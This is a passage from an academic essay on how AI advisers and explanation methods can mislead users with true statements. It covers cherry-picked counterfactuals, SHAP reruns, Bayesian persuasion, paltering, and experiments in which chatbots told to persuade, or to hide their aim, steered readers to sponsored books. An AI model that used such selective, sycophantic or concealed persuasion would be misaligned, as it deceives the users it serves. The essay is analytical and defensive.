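Simplifications are incorrect on purpose, and most of them are harmless. Maes and colleagues allow explanations to leave out non-essential information. Barez and colleagues similarly hold that a faithful explanation has to include every critical cause but need not describe every computation. The 592 euros that Ana gains from fund B is itself a simplification, because it comes from subtracting the fee from the return. If the funds instead take their fee from the balance at the end of each year, she gains about 620 euros:

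$$10{,}000 \times \left[(1.05 \times 0.998)^5 - (1.05 \times 0.988)^5\right] \approx 620$$

Ana would hardly complain about the difference, since B is still clearly better. This suggests testing whether the user would still accept an explanation after learning what it left out. "Fees make little difference over five years" fails that test, at least for someone who wants as much money as possible.

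Whether an explanation is incorrect can depend on the user. Most of the bank's applicants could accept the surrogate as a simplification, but those from the district where it fails half the time could not. It can also depend on how the provider labels the explanation. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training data and then explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor may accept that explanation as an argument for the diagnosis and use it to check whether the diagnosis is right. But if she takes it as an account of how the model works, she may trust the model with a rare disease for which it has no similar cases to copy.

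An explanation can be manipulative even if nobody lied, when it was chosen without regard for whether it is true. If the provider's sales software tests several sentences about fund A and keeps one because it sells, even though it understates the fee, that is manipulation, as in Klenk's example of automated web-page tests.

Unfaithful explanations from language models are harder to classify. Chua and Evans present some evidence that reward models, which score a model's responses during training, make the model's explanations less faithful. If the scores favour explanations that sound good over ones that mention awkward influences, training selects the text for its effect on people, much as the sales software does. But Mayne and colleagues found that misleading explanations of income predictions were associated with people's education and occupation rather than their sex or race. They conclude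 that the models mostly had trouble putting their reasoning into words and were not trying to hide bias. That is closer to honest error, but it doesn't excuse a provider that knows about these failures and still prints the text under the heading "Why we recommended this".

The clearest case is a deliberate lie, which is possible even when every statement about the funds is true. The provider could instruct the assistant to recommend A for the commission but say the reason is A's 5% return. The 5% figure is correct, so Ana can't discover the lie by checking the fund documents. To expose it, someone would have to run the assistant again with the commission set to zero and see whether it still recommends A.

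## When an explanation is biased though each statement is true

A reviewer who checks every figure in the assistant's explanation against the fund documents will catch a false fee but may not notice a missing one. For example, "Fund A earned 5% a year before fees" passes this check even if the explanation never states the fees. Carli and colleagues' first case covers both incorrect and biased explanations, so the reviewer also needs a way to recognise bias when every statement is true.

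A selection of facts is biased if it tends to lead the user to a different judgement from the one she would reach with all the relevant facts and time to weigh them. This applies Tarsney's comparison with semi-ideal conditions to the choice and presentation of true statements. Omission alone can't be the fault, because a complete description of fund A would run to hundreds of pages, and Ana would learn less from it than from a good summary.

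### Selection, order and framing

The simplest way to slant a true explanation is to leave out relevant facts, as when the assistant mentions fund A's return but not its fee. An explanation that omits nothing can still be slanted by its order or emphasis, for example if fund A's 5% return is in the headline and its fee is in the eleventh row of a table. Framing changes only the wording. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. The two statements are equivalent, but the first usually sounds more reassuring. Similarly, the assistant can tell Ana that fund A charges "only 1.2%" or that the fee takes almost a quarter of what the fund earns.

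A careful choice of facts can mislead even a perfectly rational listener, but order and framing would not. She would give the same facts the same weight in any order, and if told that 90% of cases have one outcome, she would work out that 10% do not. Order and framing affect people because their attention and memory are limited.

### Ten true facts

Suppose Ana wants to know whether a fund's manager is skilled, and she starts with even odds. Ten independent facts bear on the question. Each has a two in three chance of being favourable if the manager is skilled and a one in three chance if he isn't, so a favourable fact doubles the odds and an unfavourable one halves them. Five turn out favourable and five unfavourable. If Ana hears all ten, she ends where she began:

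$$1 \times 2^5 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 1$$

That is a probability of 50%. If she hears only the five favourable facts and trusts the assistant to have chosen them impartially, her odds rise to 32 to 1, or about 97%. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes the general mistake, in which a rational listener assumes that an AI system's examples are a fair sample when they aren't.

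A listener who knows how the facts were selected can correct for it. If Ana knows that there are ten facts and that the assistant mentions all the favourable ones and no others, she can infer that the other five are unfavourable and return to even odds. She can't do this without knowing the total, because with $n$ facts the correct odds are $2^{10-n}$ to 1 in favour of the manager. After hearing the same five facts, she should put the odds at 4 to 1 in his favour if there were eight facts in total, and 4 to 1 against him if there were twelve.

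She also needs to know the rule the assistant uses to choose facts. If it shows exactly five favourable facts whenever it can find that many, she can infer from the list only that at least five of the ten were favourable. This would be true of about 92% of skilled managers and 21% of unskilled ones, so the odds that the manager is skilled should be about 4.3 to 1, a probability of 81%. With fifty facts to choose from, nearly every manager would have five favourable ones, and she would learn almost nothing from the list. Most customers know neither the number of facts nor the rule.

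Suspicion helps a user but doesn't fully protect her. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational user talking to a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with her. In each round, she gives an opinion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The chatbot then reports one of two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. It picks at random when it is being impartial, and picks whichever better supports what she just said when it is being sycophantic. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each degree of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

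When the user assumed the chatbot was impartial, this happened significantly more often even if only 10% of its replies were sycophantic and none were false. A second kind of user knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and used its replies to estimate how sycophantic it was. She went wrong less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot once 20% of the replies were sycophantic. A chatbot limited to true statements misled her more than one that could invent evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is harder to detect when a chatbot selects true statements than when it invents evidence.

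These are simulations, and some of the increases were small. The chatbot also follows the user's opinion, whereas an assistant that earns a commission pushes everyone towards fund A. Ana might suspect that kind of bias more easily, because she can ask who pays the assistant, but she still wouldn't know how many facts it had left out.

### Several valid explanations of one decision

A provider that explains a model's decision chooses the method that generates the reasons, and different methods can give different reasons for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies, 21 of whom had run into it. Most of them considered two explanations to disagree if they listed different top features, ordered them differently, or gave a feature opposite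 signs, so that a past bankruptcy counted against an applicant in one and in her favour in the other. In 86% of the answers to a follow-up survey, people either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose between conflicting explanations.

Even a single method can give different reasons for the same decision. To measure what a feature contributes, SHAP has to fill in the features it treats as absent, often with values from a random sample of other people's data. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same credit model and the same applicant. One run ranked the loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. On a larger credit data set, with one kind of neural network, the feature that was most important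 on average came first in only 70.2% of runs. On two smaller data sets, the figure was 96–97%.

A bank that runs SHAP once and prints the result may mislead an applicant by chance, but there is no reason for chance to favour the bank. A bank that reruns SHAP until it likes the result is selecting. Suppose a feature that it would rather not mention comes first in 70.2% of runs for a particular applicant. The chance that at least one of five runs puts something else first is

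$$1 - 0.702^5 \approx 0.83$$

The bank could make the results more consistent by replacing the random sample with a fixed summary of the data, but the explanation could still be slanted. Hwang and colleagues found that on the larger data set, the top features calculated with such a summary often differed from those calculated with the full data.

Counterfactual explanations give a provider even more choice, because each mentions only a few features. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) compared 12 explanation methods, ten of them counterfactual, on 40 data sets and generated over 192,000 explanations. It found that someone with several counterfactuals to choose from can include or exclude features as they wish. Each counterfactual is correct in that making the change it describes would reverse the decision, but it contains only part of the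 information behind that decision.

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* shows how much explanations can differ for one person whom a model refused credit. One algorithm changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all fourteen features, including age and sex. The paper attributes the disagreement partly to the fact that most model decisions have no single "true internal reason". That seems right, but it doesn't make every explanation equally good. If changing an applicant's gender alone would reverse a refusal, an explanation that avoids this fact leaves out something important about the model.

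Having several explanations can be useful. Data scientists debugging their own company's model can learn from all of them, and a rejected applicant who receives several is more likely to find one she can act on. The problem arises when a provider whose interests differ from hers chooses the only one she will see.

### How a provider can exploit the choice

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warned that explanations highlighting a few features give decision makers "unchecked power". *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* describes how a provider could use this power. Before generating an explanation, a provider can tamper with the training data, or alter a biased model so that LIME and SHAP make it look harmless. It can also make changes to an input image that nobody notices but that produce a very different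 explanation.

The paper focuses on providers that change only the explanation, not the data or the model. A provider can switch techniques, for example from a surrogate model to a type of chart that doesn't show an awkward pattern. The switch may attract attention if customers compare explanations in different formats. Changing a technique's settings is harder to notice. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, lets its operator list the features that may appear, so a bank that removes gender from the list will never send an explanation that mentions it. If the technique has a random component, the provider can also rerun it until it produces a convenient explanation.

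These adjusted explanations are all technically correct, but they can do harm even when the model has no flaws to conceal. In the paper's hypothetical example, a provider suggests small, practical changes to the applicants it prefers and tells the others that they would need a far higher income or a different age. Nobody could detect the bias from a single explanation, because it lies in the difference between groups.

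### A definition of cherry-picking

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, offer a formal definition. Take an applicant $x$, a set $M$ of models and a set $H$ of explanation methods, and write $h(m, x)$ for the explanation that method $h$ gives of model $m$'s decision about $x$. Applying every method to every model gives the explanations available to the provider:

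$$S(x) = \{\, h(m, x) : m \in M,\ h \in H \,\}$$

Each random variant of a method counts as a separate method, so the set includes reruns. A utility function $u$ scores the explanations, for example by how few features they change, and a fixed rule breaks ties. An explanation $e$ is cherry-picked if another explanation ranks above it, that is, if $\operatorname{rank}_x(e) > 1$.

In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and earns €25,000. Five different changes would have got her the loan:

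| What would have got her the loan | Features changed | Rank by fewest changes | Rank by smallest overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning €28,000 and being a man | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Earning €30,000, having a permanent job and being 35 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Earning €26,000, having a permanent job and being 31 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Earning €35,000, being a man and being 32 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Earning €30,000, being a man, having a permanent job and being 35 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

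If the bank's rule is to show the explanation with the fewest changes, it has to show her the first one, which reveals that gender matters. Sending her the third would be cherry-picking. But the bank can look at all five and then announce that its rule is to show the smallest overall change, measured on rescaled values, which selects the third. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance", where the provider conceals the rule it really used and discloses a reasonable one that favours the explanation it wanted.

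Under this definition, cherry-picking is a breach of the provider's own rule for choosing explanations, which is not quite the same as bias. The definition assumes that the rule is sound and doesn't depend on the results. Without that assumption, a bank whose real rule was "never mention gender" could never cherry-pick, because it would always send the explanation its rule ranked first. A bank that sent the fourth explanation instead of the first would be cherry-picking, even though both reveal the role of gender.

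### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues tested how much an outside auditor could find out, using a standard census data set and DiCE with ten random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices). In their test, the provider secretly avoided explanations that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status.

With full access, the auditor has the code, the model, the seeds and the stated rule, and can rerun everything. When the provider claimed to show the smallest overall change, she found better explanations than the ones it had reported. When it claimed to show the fewest changes, the first ten cases gave no sign of trouble. Among the first 100 cases, 8 exposed the deception. At that rate, an audit of ten random cases would miss it 43% of the time, and an audit of fifty less than 2% of the time:

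$$0.92^{10} \approx 0.43 \qquad 0.92^{50} \approx 0.015$$

A larger audit therefore helps a good deal. But even if every case matches, the auditor learns only that the stated procedure could have produced the explanations. The provider may have tried other seeds, methods or models without disclosing them.

An auditor with partial access may lack the seeds or the model, so she has to judge whether the explanations look worse than honest ones would, and often they don't. Hinns and colleagues compared runs that could change any feature with runs that couldn't change sensitive ones such as gender, making 100 pairs with 500 people in each run. In 25 pairs, the restricted runs changed fewer features on average, which is a common measure of quality, so hiding gender can make explanations look better. This can happen because DiCE stops at the first change that works, and a narrower search sometimes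 finds one that changes fewer features.

Rejected applicants who pool their letters still have only the explanations. Hinns and colleagues prove that nobody can detect cherry-picking from explanations alone if the provider could have used any model, method and ranking rule. The applicants can detect some misreporting if the bank has said what kind of model it uses. Suppose their letters imply that earning more than €50,000 leads to approval for women but rejection for men. A simple linear model can't behave like that, so a bank that claims to use one has misreported something.

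The experiments cover one data set and mostly one program, so the exact figures may not hold for other systems. More generally, one better explanation is enough to prove cherry-picking, but ruling it out requires checking every explanation the provider could have given.

### Questions for a reviewer

Since a reviewer often can't reconstruct how a provider chose which facts to include, the most direct way to judge the result is to ask whether the omitted facts would change the user's decision. Ana would switch to fund B if she knew the fees, so the sentence about A's 5% is biased. The reviewer has to consider the omitted facts together, though. Suppose Ana invests with the manager only if the odds in his favour are at least 9 to 1, and the explanation puts them at 32 to 1. Adding any one of the five unfavourable facts would lower the odds to 16 to 1, and she would still invest, so the provider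 could defend each omission separately. Adding all five would bring the odds back to even, and she wouldn't invest.

The user may also have to decide things other than whether to buy, such as whether to complain. The woman whom the bank refused can't change her gender to get the loan, but she could complain if she knew that gender mattered. For order and framing, the reviewer can ask whether a different order or wording would change the decision, though a change alone doesn't show which version is fair. If patients accept surgery when told "90% survive" but refuse it when told "10% die", the surgeon should probably give them both figures.

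Another question is whether the user would object to the selection rule if she knew it. Almost anyone would object to "We list the five facts most likely to sell the fund". *Explanation Hacking* (2024) argues that even explanations designed to help people get a better outcome have ethical downsides, and that explanations should aim at understanding instead. For example, the rule "We show the change that is easiest for you to make" sounds helpful, but it would never mention the refused applicant's gender. Her approval of the rule counts for little unless she knows what it tends to leave out. Some people also approve too readily. Chandra and colleagues cite research in which some users noticed a chatbot's sycophancy and accepted it, including one who called it "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

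Checking whether the provider fixed its rule before it saw the results is easier, at least if the rule is dated. Hinns and colleagues recommend that providers disclose their full procedure, that policy rather than the provider determine the seeds, and that fields such as banking adopt shared standards. For investment advice, a standard could require every explanation to state the return, the fee and any commission. Such rules would make it harder for a provider to rerun SHAP or change the ranking after seeing the answers. But a provider can fix a bad rule in advance, such as never mentioning gender, and a human adviser can improvise a fair comparison of two funds without having fixed any rule.

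An explanation should therefore be judged biased or not by its effect on the user's decision. The date of the rule is evidence of how the bias arose. If a bank's letters never mention gender, although changing it would often reverse the bank's decision, the letters are biased even if the rule is ten years old. If the bank adopted the rule a week after an internal test showed that gender mattered, the reviewer has good reason to suspect that the bias is deliberate.

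## When a correct explanation serves a goal the user did not agree to

A provider can influence what a user learns before it writes an explanation. An investment company chooses which comparisons its software runs, and a manufacturer chooses which product tests to pay for. Even if either company reports every result truthfully, those results may serve it better than the customer. This is a clear example of the second case in Carli and colleagues' definition, where the explanation is correct but the goal differs from the one the user agreed to.

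### The prosecutor's test

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether a persuader can gain by controlling what a perfectly rational person finds out, even if that person knows exactly what the persuader is doing. In their example, a judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome.

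If he doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If he orders a perfect test, she convicts 30% of defendants. He does better with a test that flags every guilty defendant and also 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| **Cleared** | 0 | 40 | 40 |

When the judge sees a flag, she works out the probability of guilt with Bayes' rule:

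$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = 0.5$$

That is just enough, so she convicts. She ends up convicting 60% of defendants although she knows that 70% are innocent.

The judge reasons correctly. Her beliefs are correct on average, since a 60% chance of believing 0.5 and a 40% chance of believing 0 gives the 0.3 she started with. But the test benefits only the prosecutor. With it, the judge decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100, by convicting 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would also have been right in 70 cases if she had acquitted everyone without any test, and a perfect test would have made her right in all 100.

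The prosecutor can't flag any more innocent people, because the probability of guilt after a flag would fall below 0.5 and the judge would stop convicting. If she required a probability of 0.9, he could flag only about 3 of the 70 innocent defendants, and convictions would fall from 60 to about 33. A stricter standard therefore leads him to choose a more accurate test, provided he knows what her standard is.

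### What carries over to an AI assistant

Suppose a shopping assistant earns commission on an insurance policy that is worth buying for 30 customers in 100. The provider designs a suitability check with the same error rates as the prosecutor's test, and 60 of the 100 pass. The assistant recommends the policy to those 60 and tells each of them, "You passed our suitability check." This is true and is the real reason for the recommendation, but half of the 60 don't need the policy.

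Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender of information can gain from this kind of design if the recipient wouldn't do what the sender wants by default and a slight change in her beliefs wouldn't change her decision. Many customers who ignore an insurance offer are probably in that position. They wouldn't buy if told nothing, so the provider loses no sales when the check clears some of them.

However, the judge knows how often the test flags innocent people. In a later review, Kamenica (2019) describes the theory as being about decision makers who understand how the information arises and respond to it rationally. Few customers know the error rates of a suitability check. If they take a pass as proof that the policy suits them, the provider can pass everyone and sell 100 policies instead of 60. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the prosecutor can gain no more in any other communication game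 than in their model, but that limit doesn't hold when people misunderstand what a message means.

The prosecutor also can't hide a result once he has it. Kamenica and Gentzkow give real examples of similar constraints, such as medical journals refusing to consider a trial unless researchers registered it before enrolling patients. But an AI provider can usually rerun its analysis in private.

A conversation is also much harder to model than a single test. An economist who applied the model to persuasive AI in a post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Bayesian Persuasion*, doubts that anyone could list the possible states of the world in most practical cases. The prosecutor's example is therefore more useful for proving that truthful information can serve the other side than for predicting what a chatbot will do.

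Whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge depends on the definition of manipulation. Under Klenk's indifference view he would be manipulating her, because he chose the test to get convictions and not to reveal reasons. Under Susser and colleagues' view he would not, because he hid nothing. It seems more natural to say that he served the judge badly. The customer has a better complaint than the judge, because she would probably not have relied on the check if she had known that half of those who pass don't need the policy.

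### Promotion and helpfulness

To tell whether an explanation promotes an item or helps the user judge it, researchers can compare the two ratings from Bilgic and Mooney's 2005 test:

$$\text{gap} = \text{rating after the explanation} - \text{rating after trying the item}$$

A positive average gap means the explanation oversells, and a negative one means it undersells. An average near zero is a good sign if the individual gaps are small too. If one reader rates a book 6 and then 3, while another rates it 3 and then 6, the average gap is zero but the explanation misled both.

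Asking people which explanations they like cannot replace this test. Ahmad, Hellgren and Said (2025), in *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, showed 129 people explanations for popular film recommendations. Some explanations listed only a film's good features, and others listed good and bad ones. Participants consistently rated the purely positive explanations higher on trust, transparency, effectiveness and satisfaction. Polleti and colleagues had found that giving reasons against a product improved trust, so the preference may depend on the product or on how the explanation presents its drawbacks. Still, a provider that keeps the explanations users rate highest may end up with promotional ones.

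But Bilgic and Mooney's test can't detect a better item that the provider withheld, because it only compares an item with the user's expectations of it. Suppose the assistant truthfully tells Ana that fund A will grow by 3.8% a year after fees and never mentions fund B. Five years later she has about 12,050 euros, as she expected, and gives the fund the same rating as before. The explanation passes the test, but she has 592 euros less than she would have had in fund B.

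Detecting the loss requires comparing the recommended option with the best alternative by the user's own standard. This is simple for funds with fixed returns. For films or books, researchers could ask some users to try both the recommended item and the one a system without a sponsor would have chosen.

### Misleading with true statements

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, study paltering, the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. For example, a used car has twice failed to start in the past year and needed a mechanic. When a buyer asks whether it has ever had problems, the owner replies that it drives very smoothly and started without trouble last week in freezing weather. The owner is actively influencing what the buyer believes, rather than merely staying silent about a fault.

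In a face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played a landowner. The buyers, who secretly worked for the researchers, played the heads of a firm that built homes but planned to use this land commercially, which made it worth much more. When the sellers asked about the plans, some buyers told the truth, some lied that they would build homes, and some paltered, which means they misled the seller with a true statement, such as that they had only ever developed residential property before.

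| Buyer's answer | Average lowest price the seller would accept | Sellers who expected commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | $53.64 million | 92% |
| Palter | $46.46 million | 8% |
| Lie | $45.23 million | 3% |

The true but misleading answer lowered the price about 85% as much as the lie did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Before the sellers learned the real plan, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. Afterwards, they rated the honesty of truthful buyers at 5.99 out of 7, palterers (those who gave the true but misleading answer) at 2.98 and liars at 2.32. The difference between palterers and liars was not significant either.

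People who mislead others judge lying and paltering very differently. In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling the unreliable car for a one-dollar bonus. When the choice was between telling the truth and paltering, 71% paltered. When it was between telling the truth and lying, only 55% lied, even though lying gave a better chance of a sale (80%) than paltering did (60%). If staff who approve a chatbot's sales text feel the same way, they will reject the lie "A's fee is lower than B's" and accept the palter "Fund A earned 5% a year before fees", although the customer may lose the same amount.

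*Artful Paltering* calls for caution because other papers by Francesca Gino, one of its authors, came under suspicion of data fabrication, which she denies. On the Many Co-Authors page *Living #49*, where her co-authors recorded who collected the paper's data, three of them say she helped collect data only for a survey of executives, not for the experiments, and the fourth doesn't know.

Another experiment by Rogers and colleagues found that people judge a palter more harshly when it answers a direct question. People constantly ask chatbots direct questions. If Ana asks which fund is cheaper and the assistant replies that fund A's manager has thirty years of experience, it has steered her away from the fact she asked for.

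### Chatbots that promote sponsored products

The largest recent experiment on sponsored recommendations gives a sense of how much a chatbot can influence people's choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored, so sponsorship was unrelated to whether a book suited the reader. Some people used an ordinary search page that put the sponsored books first. Others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

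| How the system promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Choosing at random would have produced a share of about 20%. The chatbot that gave neutral descriptions is the closest case to a correct explanation that serves someone else's goal, and it raised the share only modestly. The share rose much more when Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to persuade.

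That jump doesn't show what true statements alone can do, because the chatbots embellished descriptions of sponsored books far more often than those of other books, though outright fabrication was rare. But the techniques most strongly associated with success don't require falsehood. They included attaching warnings and reservations to the other books and describing them briefly and flatly. In the ordinary persuasion group, descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. These are correlations, because the models chose their own techniques in response to each reader. But they suggest that a reviewer should read an assistant's descriptions of the options it doesn't recommend as closely as its description of the one it does.

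In the ordinary persuasion group, only 22.3% of readers reported noticing any bias. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its aim, this fell to 14.6%. The chatbot also stopped using some of its most effective techniques and sold fewer sponsored books, though still far more than the search page did.

After choosing, each reader could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, and it is evidence that readers had not merely given in. But they had not read the book yet, so the choice measures how much they expected to like it. To learn whether the chatbots helped them, researchers would need Bilgic and Mooney's second rating. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage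 points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

The stakes were low, and people may be more careful with savings than with a seven-dollar book. But models also push more expensive products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes earlier work by Wu and colleagues, who gently steered 23 models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of the models recommended it. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiments a hundred times with each of twelve models and tested four prompts that users could add for protection. A request for a table, about thirty tokens long, was enough to defeat the sponsored recommendations. This fits Masters and colleagues' finding that an adviser that only ranked routes in a table had little influence. A table leaves less room for unenthusiastic descriptions of the cheaper flight,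 but travellers have to suspect a problem before they think of asking for a table.

### What disclosure changes

The obvious remedy is to tell users about the conflict of interest, and users ask for this. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a small exploratory survey of 48 people, whose most common concern about adverts in chatbot answers was trust and objectivity. The paper concludes that people will tolerate such adverts only if providers disclose them clearly.

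In 2005, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore gave an early reason to doubt that disclosing a conflict of interest protects the people being advised. In their experiment, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was high. When those advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration.

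In the book experiment, warnings and labels also offered little protection. They lowered the share of readers who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant, and more than half of the readers who saw the labels still chose one. The reduction may be larger than this estimate, since the reported margins of error are compatible with anything from no reduction to one of about 12 points. The labelled group also took part a few weeks after the unlabelled one.

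Unlike the human advisers, the chatbots used almost the same techniques with the disclosure label as without it, except that they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. But if a label reduces sales, a provider could automatically test different wordings and may find a stronger pitch that recovers the lost sales.

A blunter disclosure has worked better, at least for opinions about policy. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. The study compared three versions of the chatbot. One had no label, and another told participants only that they were about to talk to an AI. The third also told them that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it was instructed not to admit this during the conversation, then showed them the full instructions.

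The two experiments differ in subject and method, so the disclosure alone may not explain the contrast, but it plausibly contributes. A "Sponsored" label describes a product, whereas the fuller disclosure describes the adviser's behaviour. Salvi and colleagues suspect that readers noticed the label without connecting it to what the chatbot was telling them. In Ana's case, the label would be a small "Partner fund" badge beside fund A, and the fuller disclosure would be a notice that the assistant has instructions to get her to buy that fund.

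Carli and colleagues claim that manipulation is just as likely to occur and do harm when the provider declares it, which seems too strong given the newer result. But less persuasion isn't always better for users. If a notice makes people distrust every recommendation, some will reject advice that would have helped them. A good disclosure should reduce sales of fund A to people who would be better off in B, without deterring the few for whom A is right.

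Even a disclosure that everyone understands has a limit. The prosecutor's judge knows his motive and the exact error rates of his test, yet she decides no better than she would without the test. Knowing about the conflict keeps her from trusting the flag too much, but it doesn't supply the evidence he chose not to collect. Similarly, once Ana hears about the commission, she knows that the recommendation gives her little information, but she still needs both fees to choose well.

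### Divergence for the user's own good

A provider may also replace the agreed goal with one it considers better for the user. Suppose someone asks a music service for songs she will like. To broaden her taste, it adds a song from a genre she never listens to and explains, truthfully, that the guitarist used to be in her favourite band. She will assume the service expects her to like the song. Maes and colleagues warn that users may reject even well-intentioned efforts like this if they find them manipulative or think they impose a contested idea of fairness.

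A policy described as good for listeners may mainly benefit lesser-known artists, as the word "fairness" suggests. Salvi and colleagues similarly list nudging people towards more sustainable products as a possible benefit of shopping assistants, although most of that benefit would go to people other than the shopper. The provider may also gain, so a reviewer could check whether the service would still recommend the unfamiliar songs if they cost it more in royalties than the familiar ones.

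If the benefit to the listener is real, the service can usually ask her. A message such as "A fifth of this list comes from genres you don't usually play, and you can switch this off" makes variety part of what she has agreed to. A notice beside each song is unnecessary and might spoil the surprise.

These cases are harder to judge when the user would refuse the other goal. Someone tells a diet app that she wants to lose ten kilos in three weeks, which is dangerous. The app gives her a five-month plan and truthfully describes it as "effective and proven", knowing that she will think it meets her deadline. This is paltering for her benefit. The app could instead openly decline her goal and offer the slower plan. She might then switch to an app that gives her the faster plan, which is the best argument for misleading her. If the danger is serious enough, that argument might justify the deception,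 but she would still have followed the plan because of a false belief the app had deliberately encouraged.

An open refusal is not manipulation, even though the app departs from her stated goal. Carli and colleagues' second case should therefore cover only recommendations that replace the user's goal without her agreement.

### How much divergence is too much

Few advisers want exactly what their clients want. Ana's provider, for example, has to earn money. If any difference in aims made a correct explanation manipulative, all commercial advice would be manipulative.

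Closer preferences don't guarantee better information either. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that they can reduce how much one side tells the other. For example, a judge as keen to convict as the prosecutor would convict without any test, so the prosecutor would have no reason to order one. If Ana already leaned towards fund A, an assistant that earned commission on it could keep quiet.

A more useful question is what the provider's aim changed. Suppose fund C has the same return and the same 0.2% fee as fund B, but pays the provider a commission. The provider's aim only decided between two funds that were equally good for Ana, so recommending C rather than B costs her nothing and the divergence is harmless.

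Now suppose C charges 0.25%. After five years, Ana would have about 12,612 euros in C and 12,642 in B. She might happily give up 30 euros for free advice, but that is her decision. The provider could tell her, "Fund B would leave you about 30 euros better off, but we earn a commission on C, which pays for this service." She would then know the provider's motive, its effect on this recommendation and the alternative, none of which she would learn from "We may receive payments from selected partners."

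The same sentence helps to identify manipulation. For fund A, the provider would have to disclose that B would leave Ana about 592 euros better off, and most people with her goal would then buy B. If Ana would not buy A after being told this, the provider is relying on her not knowing how its own aim has shaped the advice. That makes the explanation manipulative, even if every statement in it is true. If she would buy A anyway, perhaps because she likes its manager, the provider has still withheld something she was entitled to know, but it is harder to say that the omission caused the sale.

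A disclosure shouldn't count for much if customers don't take it in. In the book experiment, readers who saw the labels correctly identified the promoted books only about a third of the time. A provider might not expect that when it designs a label. But once it learns from its own tests that most customers don't understand the label, it can no longer claim to have told them. If it keeps the label because sales are holding up, it is relying on their ignorance.

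## When both the explanation and the goal are wrong

Carli and colleagues' third case combines a wrong explanation with a wrong goal. It can do more harm than the first two cases would suggest, because the false explanation hides the change of goal. A customer who knows both funds' fees can see that fund A doesn't serve her goal, even if nobody mentions the commission. If the assistant gives her false fees, she can no longer tell this from the fees.

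Suppose the assistant recommends fund A to earn the commission and shows Ana a table with the fees swapped, so that A seems to charge 0.2% and B 1.2%. Ana compares the fees and buys A. The table supports the recommendation and the recommendation seems to fit her goal, so she has no reason to check either.

### Correcting one failure at a time

If someone corrects only the table, Ana sees the assistant recommending a fund that costs a percentage point more each year. She said she wanted as much money as possible, so she will probably ask why, and an honest answer would have to mention the commission.

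If someone instead stops the commission from influencing the assistant but leaves the table uncorrected, the assistant recommends B while the table shows B as the more expensive fund. Ana notices a contradiction too. She may wrongly trust the table and buy A, but she has a reason to look up the fees, and the funds' documents will show that the table is wrong.

But some false explanations are consistent with a good recommendation. For example, Ana would see no sign of a problem in a false claim that B earned more than A before fees.

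A false fee is also harder to notice than a missing one. If the assistant leaves the fees out, Ana may wonder what they are, but if it gives her the swapped table, she has less reason to ask.

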